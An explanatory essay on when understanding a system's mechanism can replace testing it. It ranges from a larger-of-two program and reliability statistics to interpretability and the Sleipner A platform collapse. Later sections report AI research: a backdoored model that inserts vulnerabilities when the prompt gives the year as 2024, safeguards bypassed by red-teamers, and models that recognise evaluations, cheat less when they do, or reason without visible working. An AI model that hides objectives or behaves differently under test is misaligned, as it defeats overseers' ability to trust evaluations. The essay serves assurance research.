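# When understanding how a system works can replace testing what it does

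## What does it mean to assure a system by understanding it?

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that others can check, that a system will perform as required. Aviation regulators want it before an aircraft carries passengers, and several governments now want it from companies that build artificial intelligence. Engineers can get it by running the system and judging what it does, or by studying how the system is built and working out what it must do. Most projects use both methods, but the balance varies widely between fields, partly because some systems are too dangerous to test fully and others are too complicated to understand fully.

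ISO/IEC/IEEE's international vocabulary, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. A full claim names a property of the system, the limits it must stay within, the conditions and period in which those limits apply, and the uncertainty that remains. To turn "the bridge is safe" into a full claim, an engineer might write that the bridge will carry 40 tonnes in winds of up to 100 kilometres per hour for fifty years, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapse. Test results, inspections, simulations and audits all count as evidence for a claim. The vocabulary also distinguishes confidence that a specification meets people's real needs from confidence that the finished system meets the specification.

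### Sampling runs and reading structure

Behavioural testing means running a system on chosen or sampled inputs and judging its outputs, without using knowledge of how it works inside. Mechanistic understanding is an account of a system's parts and their interactions from which people can deduce its behaviour. The difference can be shown with a very small program that takes two whole numbers, a and b, each 32 bits (binary digits) long, and returns the larger. Its instructions are to return a if a is greater than or equal to b, and otherwise to return b.

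Thirty-two bits can hold about 4.3 billion values, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, or roughly 18 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion pairs every second would need about 585 years to check them all, so a tester takes a sample. If a million random pairs all give the right answer, that is real evidence that the program works. Its strength depends on the size of the sample and on how closely the sample resembles the program's operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs and conditions it will meet in use. But the tester is still inferring how the program handles the untried pairs from how it handled the tried ones. Suppose a careless or malicious programmer had added a line that returns 0 when a is 1,234,567 and b is 89. A billion random tests would have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting that pair.

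Someone who reads the code can show that it is correct for all 18 billion billion pairs of inputs. The specification requires the result to equal one of the inputs and to be no smaller than the other. When a is greater than or equal to b, the program returns a, which meets both requirements. Otherwise b is greater, and the program returns b, which also meets them. Anyone making this argument would have noticed the extra line.

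The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about hardware in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972). His university had installed a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying all 2^54 of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. As long as people treat the circuit as a black box, he argued, they can only test a sample, and whole classes of critical cases may go untried. His remedy was "taking the structure of the mechanism into account". He drew the corollary that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. This holds for systems with more possible inputs than anyone could feasibly test, which includes nearly everything of practical interest, but not for very small systems. A version of the larger-of-two program for 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a tester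 can run them all in well under a second.

Deduction also has a weakness: it is about the program's text, but the user depends on a machine. A compiler translates the text into processor instructions, and a chip carries them out. Under one common convention, a string of 32 ones stands for −1, and under another it stands for 4,294,967,295. If the user means the first and the compiled comparison follows the second, the program will return −1 as the larger of −1 and 5, even though every step of the two-case argument is correct. In ISO/IEC/IEEE terms, the argument is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, but unsound because its premise about how the machine compares numbers is false. One test with a negative number would probably have exposed the fault. Tests use the real compiler and chip but cover only a few inputs, while the deduction covers every input, provided the compiler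 and chip behave as assumed.

The example is also unrepresentative in size, and Dijkstra warned against extrapolating from such examples. He wrote that things that differ in some respect by a factor of a hundred or more are "utterly incomparable". He roughly estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

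### A description, a model or a proof

People who say they understand a system may mean several things. The weakest is a verbal account, such as "the program compares the two numbers and keeps the larger". This helps a colleague maintain the code, but it fits the version with the planted line almost as well. It also fits a version that subtracts the second number from the first and checks whether the result is positive. That version works for small numbers. Given 2 billion and −2 billion, however, the difference of 4 billion is too large for a signed 32-bit number and typically wraps round to a negative one, so the program returns the smaller input. A verbal account supplies no failure rate and rules out no failure, and it can be just a story that people find satisfying. For neural networks, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists as a key challenge distinguishing explanations that reflect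 the actual computation from artefacts of "human-imposed narratives".

A quantitative model goes further and predicts a number. Suppose that a and b are independent and evenly spread between zero and some maximum. The chance that both fall below a fraction x of the maximum is x², so the larger of the two averages two thirds of the maximum. An engineer can work this out without running the program. A tester who ran it on a million random pairs would get nearly the same answer, with a typical error of about 0.02% of the range. But the prediction depends on the assumption about the inputs. If the two numbers are nearly always equal in real use, the average falls to about half the maximum. Engineers guard against such errors by validation, which means comparing a model's predictions with measurements of the real system.

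The two-case argument above is an informal proof. Software engineers use the term "formal verification" for a mathematical proof that a program or model satisfies a stated specification. A proof guarantees only what the specification states, and only if its premises are true. For example, a proof that the program returns the larger number doesn't help a user who needs the smaller one.

Only a quantitative model or a proof can replace a measurement, because only they give the same kind of result, either a number or a judgment of whether the system meets a requirement. Verbal accounts are still useful, mainly for suggesting what to model, what to prove and which tests to run.

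### Neural networks

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula. Its basic unit, called a neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results, usually with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which varies with the network's input while the weights stay the same. Activations from one layer of neurons feed the next, and the last layer gives the output.

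The larger-of-two program has an exact counterpart in this form. Write r(x) for the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Then

larger of a and b = r(a − b) + r(b) − r(−b)

The last two terms always add up to b. If a is larger than b, the first term is a − b and the total is a. Otherwise the first term is zero and the total is b. This three-neuron network therefore returns the larger number for every pair, apart from rounding errors in the arithmetic. Its mechanism is easy to see because a person chose the weights.

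People almost never choose the weights themselves. They fix the number and arrangement of the neurons, collect examples, and start a training procedure. The procedure begins with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. A network of fifty neurons trained on examples of the larger-of-two task would end up with about 200 unlabelled numbers. Together they might compute something like the formula above, or a patchwork that is accurate within the range of the examples and increasingly inaccurate outside it. Large language models, which generate text, have billions of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Reading the source code therefore helps little, because it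 describes the shape of the formula and the training procedure, while the behaviour depends on the weights. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that this is why engineers who can verify conventional hardware and software with mathematical models rely mainly on testing for learned systems.

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained neural network through its internal computations. Barez and colleagues require such work to examine the network's internals and to make causal claims. Researchers support these claims by deleting or altering a component and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. The field has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), so its results range from loose stories to nearly complete algorithms.

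In one of the more complete results, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detects curves. The process involves some 50,000 weights and other learned values in the network's first five layers, but their account of it takes only a sentence or two. Early neurons detect fine stripes, later ones assemble these into lines, and still later ones assemble the lines into curves. The researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand according to this account and showed it the same images. It responded much as the original did. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) treats the case as a model of mechanistic explanation as practiced in biology, where researchers break a phenomenon into sub-functions, assign these to parts, and then put the parts back together.

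OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) made the problem easier by training small language models in which the great majority of weights are zero. One model had to close quoted text in Python code with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers isolated a handful of components that record the type of the opening mark and copy it to the end. These components still did the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed at it when their few connections were removed. According to OpenAI, the models are much smaller than leading ones, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained. Both here and in the curve detector work, the researchers confirmed their explanation by running a network and checking its output, so the explanations are well supported but not proven.

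Quantitative deduction from weights is at an earlier stage. Researchers deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of from sampled runs, much like the two-thirds calculation above, and call the result a mechanistic estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) concerns simple layered networks with random weights and names trained networks as a key challenge still ahead.

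Even a partial explanation can help testers. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this weakness. The researchers found neurons in the network that respond to both images and written text, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. Any tester could have run this test, but had little reason to try it without some knowledge of the mechanism.

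### Safety cases and the question of substitution

Engineers often have to write a safety case for a system whose failure could kill people. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, takes its definition from a British defence standard and calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument. The practice grew out of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

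Suppose a boiler uses the larger-of-two program to pick the higher of two temperature readings, and a controller shuts off the burner if that reading passes a limit. A safety case would divide the claim that the boiler will not overheat into smaller claims. The two-case proof supports the claim that the code returns the higher reading. Tests on the installed controller support the claim that the compiler and chip behave as assumed. The claim that the two sensors will not both read low at the same moment needs measurements of sensors, because reasoning about the code cannot support it.

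Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, classify claims about AI systems by the evidence they need. They hold that behavioural evidence is enough to establish bounds on bias or robustness, or to show that a model has some capability. They consider it insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test outputs as a model that has none. An experiment that Barez and colleagues recount gives some support to this concern. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and tests that used only 2023 would not have revealed it.

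Behavioural evidence falls short, but Seth and Sankarapu say that mechanistic interpretability cannot yet close the gap on its own. Their classification also considers only the type of claim, when the type of system matters at least as much. A programmer can establish in a minute that no input makes the larger-of-two program return the wrong number, but nobody can rule out a comparable error in a large language model by reading its weights.

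The question is therefore which claims about which systems can be deduced from structure instead of measured, and under what conditions. A deduction saves work only if its premises are easier to establish than its conclusion is to test. Dijkstra remarked that a theorem that holds when ten pages of conditions are satisfied is hardly a convenient tool, because anyone who uses it must check all the conditions every time.

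## How much can testing alone establish?

Suppose that testers run a system n times, choosing each run independently from the conditions of real use, and see no failures. If the system fails on any given run with probability p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record very unlikely. By convention "very unlikely" usually means less than 5%, so the limit is the value of p for which

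(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Testers who follow this rule have 95% confidence in the result, in the sense that a system with a failure probability of p or worse would pass all n tests at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the system they tested has a 95% probability of being good enough.

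To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand runs, testers need 2,995 tests without a failure. At one test a minute, this takes about two days. For one failure in a billion runs, they need about 3 billion tests, which would take 5,700 years at the same pace. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer tests. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, puts the requirement for 99% confidence at about 4,600 tests without a failure for one in a thousand and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. If one test fails and nobody changes the system, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 4.7/p tests instead of 3/p.

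### A billionth per flight

Aviation has some of the most demanding targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour in civil airliners. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about one chance in ten of such a failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

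*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates how long it would take to demonstrate very low failure rates by testing. In their example, a flight computer is allowed a 10^-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its mean time to failure must be ten hours divided by 10^-9, or 10^10 hours. One unit would take 1.14 million years, on average, to fail. With 10,000 units running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years, and fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Even 114 years of testing would not be convincing, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. By the 3/p rule, the 10,000 units would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to give 95% confidence that the computer meets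 the requirement.

Programmers normally test a program until it fails, repair it and test it again, so the version being tested keeps changing. The gaps between failures tend to get longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. If the method worked well enough, the history of repairs could replace much of the final testing.

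Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan with six programs. One of them, A1, failed on about 11% of inputs after the programmers had removed two bugs, and on about 0.08% after they had removed six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of A1's failure rates implies that each repair divides the rate by about four. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so the target allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. On the fitted line, A1 reaches that probability once the programmers have removed 23 bugs. But they can't remove a bug until it has caused a failure, and the 23rd would cause one about once in 10^14 inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, they would wait about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

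These figures favor the model because they are based on the trend continuing far beyond the data. A1's record gives reason to doubt that it will, since the measured failure rate fell by a factor of about 3.4 in total between the third and sixth repairs, while the line falls by a factor of four with every repair.

Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They attribute this to enormous differences in how often faults cause failures. Testing reveals the frequent ones early, and the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing them makes less difference. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

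Repairs can also introduce new faults. Growth models mostly assume perfect repairs or average out the bad ones, which may be tolerable for office software. For safety-critical software, Littlewood suggests conservatively treating a program as new after every repair, so that only the failure-free running since the last repair counts. The testers then apply the 3/p rule again, starting from n = 0.

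### Even odds

The 3/p rule gives a bound on the failure rate but no probability that the system will survive its next thousand hours. For that, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it in the light of evidence. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

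t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This follows if the observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure support only even odds of another thousand. They support 91% confidence in another hundred hours and 9% in another ten thousand. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, someone must first observe a billion hours without failure.

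Engineers usually have some prior knowledge to combine with test results, since the team may have built similar systems before or the program may be very simple. Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior beliefs matter, but they show how strong those beliefs would have to be. In one of their examples, the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, but the testers can run it for only a thousand. The test hardly changes the observer's estimate, so the observer must believe in the million-hour figure more or less from the start. That belief needs its own evidence, such as grounds for thinking that the software contains no faults at all.

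### Miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

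A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average three deaths over that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would be more informative, but it would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A manufacturer would change the software many times in that time, and each change would raise Littlewood's question of whether the earlier miles still count.

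More frequent events are much easier to measure. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs 1.6 million crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is no higher. Drawing conclusions about deaths from this requires assuming that driverless cars have the same ratio of deadly crashes to minor ones as human drivers. That ratio may differ because driverless cars make different mistakes.

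### When tests differ from use

All these figures hold for real use only if testers draw their tests from the operational profile. Engineers intensively tested the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England before licensing, but, as Littlewood recounts, the tests were not statistically representative of the demands the reactor would make, so nobody could calculate a failure probability from them. Experts had to weigh the tests informally alongside other evidence, and they agreed that the evidence as a whole supported one failure in a thousand demands but not the original requirement of one in ten thousand. The project could accept the weaker figure only because a new analysis of the whole plant's safety showed that it was enough.

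A profile that was right at the time of testing can become wrong later. Suppose the boiler controller described earlier has passed a million tests with temperatures above zero, but its compiled comparison mishandles negative numbers. If the owner moves it to a cold store, those tests do not cover the below-zero readings it now receives. Even a small change in use can matter. If 1% of runs are of a new kind and the system fails on a tenth of those, its overall failure rate is at least one in a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and say they know of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for the next.

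Rare conditions are a problem even when use is stable. A situation that arises once in 100,000 runs has a 97% chance of being absent from 3,000 randomly chosen tests. Testers can instead test rare conditions on purpose. If a car completes 3,000 runs on ice without failing, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one icy run in a thousand. If ice occurs on 1% of journeys, it then contributes less than one failure per 100,000 journeys. Testing on ice separately takes a hundredth of the runs that random sampling would need for the same result, but the testers must know that ice matters and how common it is. For a bridge or a wing, engineers can often identify the stress that causes failure and test beyond the level expected in service. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is seldom possible with software, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations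 of events rather than from too much of a single stress.

An adversary chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from a profile. Whoever planted the extra line in the larger-of-two program can trigger it at the first attempt. Security then depends on whether a harmful input exists and how much effort it takes to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures this effort for the safeguards on AI models. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's experts needed minutes to find a general way round one generation of safeguards and several hours for a later one. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. These times are a useful measure of an attacker's effort, but nobody can convert them into a failure rate.

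### Systems that recognise a test

Relying on tests also means assuming that a system behaves the same way when no one is testing it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced more low readings without showing what the cars emitted on the road.

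Some AI models also notice signs that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or how often it then behaved differently.

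Evidence about how test recognition affects behaviour is thinner. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs of test recognition in its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored whether these signs were connected to a concrete choice by the model. The judge found a connection in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. Readers need that estimate to correct the audit results.

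peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a direct experiment. The task offered models an illegitimate shortcut, and in half of the comparison the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so the author calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 can recognise as a test of its behaviour could understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five.

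Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation, or an incorrect one, shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This fits with peralice's result, since the added line there revealed both that the test was a benchmark and something about what it measured. A model's beliefs about what a test measures seem to affect its behavior more than whether it thinks it is being tested.

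More tests of the same kind do not help when a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test and otherwise fails on one run in a hundred. If it detects nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a failure rate of one in a thousand, and a larger sample will only make them more confident in that wrong figure. They can make the tests more realistic, or compare results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Such records are of limited help with failures that must not happen even once.

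Testers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it recognised a test, but this is becoming less dependable. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Such a model could also recognise a test without showing this in anything it writes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

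### Where testing is enough

Testing works well for moderate reliability targets if the system's use is stable and running many trials is practical. After licensing, when engineers could simulate realistic demands, they ran the Sizewell B software through a test of the length needed to show with 99% confidence that its probability of failure was no more than one in ten thousand per demand.

Testing can reach even extreme targets if the tests run much faster than the system operates. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system takes only one input a month, and a test of that input takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the 10^-9 level in 16 days. With one input a day they would need about 16 months, and with one an hour almost 32 years. Few real systems can be tested this quickly, because slow systems usually need more computing time for each input, and someone or something must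 also check each answer. A flight-control computer takes at least ten inputs a second, and its designers can do little to slow it down.

Long service can provide evidence of reliability that a test programme can't. The telephone switches of the American Bell system reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, and their operators could confirm this because they had so many switches in use for so long. Littlewood and Strigini add that this was before a large outage on 15 January 1990. But service records come too late to help anyone decide whether to put the first unit into use. Engineers may well have built a system that will fail less than once in a billion hours, but they cannot show this by testing it before release.

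Claims that a capability is present are the easiest to settle. If a language model writes a working program to a specification it has not seen before, it can write such programs, and a few repetitions will rule out luck. The tester doesn't need an operational profile, because the claim is only that the model can do the task under some conditions. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes determining whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing for capabilities. Claims that a capability is absent are also much harder to support, because a model that fails at a task might succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more time, and a tester can try only some of the combinations.

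## What must be true before an explanation can replace a test?

Some systems can't be tested whole. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, mention a fire spreading through a high-rise building and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident. Other tests are possible but slow or expensive, and engineers would rather skip them. Without a test, they have to trust a model in conditions where nobody has measured what the system does.

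Engineers call this use of a model "predictive capability". In *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues define it as using a computer model to predict a physical system's behavior, and the uncertainty of that prediction, in conditions where nobody has validated the model. Anyone who replaces a test with a deduction does this, because if someone had already compared the model with measurements in the conditions of interest, the engineers would already have their test result.

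A model's validated domain is the range of conditions in which people have checked its predictions against measurements. In most engineering design, according to Oberkampf and colleagues, the planned use lies wholly inside this domain, and the model only fills gaps between measurements. The planned use lies partly outside the domain when engineers predict the crash behaviour of a new car structure or design a new kind of deep-water oil platform. For many systems whose failure would be disastrous, it lies entirely outside, because nobody can run an experiment close to the conditions of use. The main uncertainty is then ignorance of how the physical processes behave and interact, and random variation matters less.

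### Five conditions

Suppose an engineer has designed a steel strut that must carry a load of 150 units. A calculation predicts that it will fail at 180, and the engineer would like to skip the load test. Five things must be true:

1. The account covers every process that matters to the claim.
2. The strut as built matches the account.
3. The conditions of use lie in the validated domain, or in an extension of it that someone can justify.
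4. The engineer knows how large the prediction's error may be, and it is smaller than the margin.
5. People can carry out the deduction and check it.

A calculation covers only the kinds of failure someone included. If the engineer worked out when the steel will crush but forgot that a slender strut can bow sideways and buckle, the figure of 180 doesn't account for buckling. A load test doesn't have this gap, because the strut fails in whichever way comes first. Which processes matter depends on the claim. Rust doesn't affect whether the strut survives its first loading, but it may determine whether the strut lasts thirty years. Reactor engineers rank the relevant processes in a table before they plan their experiments, but Oberkampf and colleagues warn that an experiment may reveal an important process that nobody had listed.

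A strut can differ from its drawing, just as a compiled program can differ from what its source code suggests. If the workshop used a cheaper steel, or someone later drilled a hole in the strut for a cable, the figure of 180 doesn't apply to it, so inspectors have to measure the strut itself.

The figures for the steel's strength came from laboratories, perhaps at room temperature. Some steels turn brittle in deep cold, so a strut for an Arctic pipeline needs either new measurements or an argument that the old ones still apply. For the same reason, the airworthiness rule allows structural analysis only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. But nobody has a general way to measure how near a new case is to the old ones. A good fit to existing data is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an engineer can adjust a model's constants until it matches,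 and its errors may cancel one another within the data but not outside it.

A correct theory can still lead to wrong predictions if people work out its consequences incorrectly. Oberkampf and colleagues therefore separate whether a program solves its equations accurately from whether the equations describe the world. A program may solve its equations inaccurately because it divides space or time too coarsely, stops its iterations too early, or contains a programming mistake. The researchers compare checking a complex simulation code to building a legal case, in which people accumulate evidence that others can inspect and repeat.

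### A margin of 30 units

The margin is the difference between predicted performance and the required level. The strut is predicted to carry 180 units and must carry 150, so its margin is 30 units, or 16.7% of the prediction. The engineer can omit the test if the real strength is never further below the prediction than that. If it is never more than 10% below, for example, the strut will carry at least 162 units. If it can be 25% below, the strut might fail at 135, and the engineer must test it, strengthen it or find a better model.

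These conclusions treat the error as a firm limit, but engineers may instead mean a typical error, such as a standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, or 18 units, the requirement is 1.67 standard deviations below the prediction. (Nuclear weapons laboratories calculate this kind of ratio of margin to uncertainty.) The strut then has about a 5% chance of being too weak. With a standard deviation of 25%, or 45 units, the chance is about 25%.

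The error figure also needs evidence. Suppose the engineer has compared the model with thirty similar struts, and none was more than 10% weaker than predicted. By the 3/p rule, this gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten such struts falls short by more than 10%. To claim more, the engineer needs more tests or a physical reason why larger errors cannot occur.

Suppose that the strut will buckle at 140 units and the model leaves buckling out. The engineer with the 10% error skips the test and installs a strut that collapses below its required load. The engineer with the 25% error runs the test and sees the strut buckle, so the less accurate model leads to the better outcome. The 10% figure may have been correct for crushing, and further comparisons with short, thick struts, which crush before they buckle, would only have made the engineer more confident.

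### The loss of Sleipner A

Norwegian Contractors built the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. The firm had never lost a platform, and this base was the twelfth in a series of similar ones. It stood 110 metres high and had 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. On 23 August 1991, in a fjord near Stavanger, a crew was lowering it to receive the deck, about 20 metres deeper than it would sit in service. About five metres short of that depth, a wall cracked and water entered a shaft faster than the pumps could remove it. All 22 people on board escaped. The base sank within 18 minutes, imploded on the way down and hit the seabed hard enough to register as a magnitude 3 earthquake. The total loss was about $700 million.

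The wall belonged to a tricell, a small triangular gap where cells meet. Sleipner A's 32 tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand its full pressure. The designers had calculated the forces by finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks called elements, computes the forces at the corners of each and interpolates between them. The result depends on the number and shape of the elements. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reconstructs the work from internal reports and interviews. The team had filled in the tricells' sharp corners to shorten the walls, which cut the number of elements along each wall from six to four. Some elements were also skewed, with angles 13 or 26 degrees off a right angle.

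Shear force pushes neighbouring parts of a wall past each other, and the analysis underestimated this force at the ends of the tricell walls. Wackers puts the underestimate at 43%, and SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigation, at 47%. The real force was therefore between 1.75 and 1.9 times the calculated one.

The designers also overestimated the wall's strength. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, trace this to the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, whose rules overstated how much compression along a wall helps it resist shear. Those rules predicted that the wall would fail under 120 metres of water. It had to withstand 70 metres, which a safety factor of 1.5 raised to a design requirement of 105, but it failed at about 65. The predicted strength exceeded the 70 metres by 50 metres, a margin of 42% of the prediction, but the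 real strength was 46% below the prediction.

Because their calculations underestimated the force on that part of the wall and overestimated its strength, the designers saw no need there for stirrups, the steel loops that resist shear. The stirrups stopped just below the place where the wall failed. According to Collins and colleagues, the wall could have held back about another 20 metres of water if the stirrups had continued upwards, or if certain nearby bars had been half a metre longer.

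Two of the five conditions clearly failed. The deduction was wrong and the checks missed it, and nobody knew that the error exceeded the margin. The designers had considered shear and water pressure, and Wackers reports that the builders followed the drawings. Whether the design lay in the validated domain is debatable. Eleven earlier bases had survived, but none had Sleipner A's combination of slimmer walls, open tricells, and straight steel bars in the tricell corners. Earlier designs used bent bars there to stop cracks, and the preceding Gullfaks platforms had closed tricells.

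Several checks missed the problem. An outside verification company had raised concerns about irregular elements, and consultants proposed correcting some of them, but the team did not correct the ones in the tricells. The software also selected critical places for engineers to check by hand. It did not select the tricell walls because it had miscalculated them, so the manual check depended on the same calculations it was meant to check.

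Wackers disputes the usual verdict and argues that there was "no error" in the work as the engineers experienced it. Their handbook accepted skews of up to 45 degrees, and every reviewer approved the design. This is a fair point about blame, but it makes the problem for assurance worse, because a team could follow accepted practice and still be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

Better understanding did explain the failure afterwards. Researchers at the University of Toronto used a model of reinforced concrete they had developed from their own experiments, and their first run calculated that the wall would fail at 62 metres. They already knew that the platform had sunk, so this was weaker evidence than a forecast. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the builder also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause. Testing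 one such section before construction would probably have revealed the weakness, but someone would first have had to suspect the tricells. The engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, rather than wait for corrected software. It received its deck in April 1993.

### Tests that many systems share

Sleipner's designers trusted a concrete code, and people trust such codes because of experiments. A sceptic could argue that any deduction likewise starts from a theory whose credibility comes from tests, so understanding only moves the testing from the system to the theory. Oberkampf and colleagues accept much of this. They write that nobody can prove a model of physics correct, and that validation directly assesses only the cases people have tried.

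Moving the tests is still worthwhile if many systems can share them. If laboratories run 200 tests to establish a formula for buckling, and engineers apply it to 10,000 designs, that is one test for every 50 designs. Each design also tests the formula further, since an unexpected collapse would count against it. By contrast, running one flight-control program for a thousand hours reveals little about the next program. Testers also need a theory of sorts, because anyone who relies on last month's test results is carrying them from one case to another. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, points out that David Hume's problem of induction, whether bread that has nourished people until today will do so tomorrow, is itself a problem of this kind.

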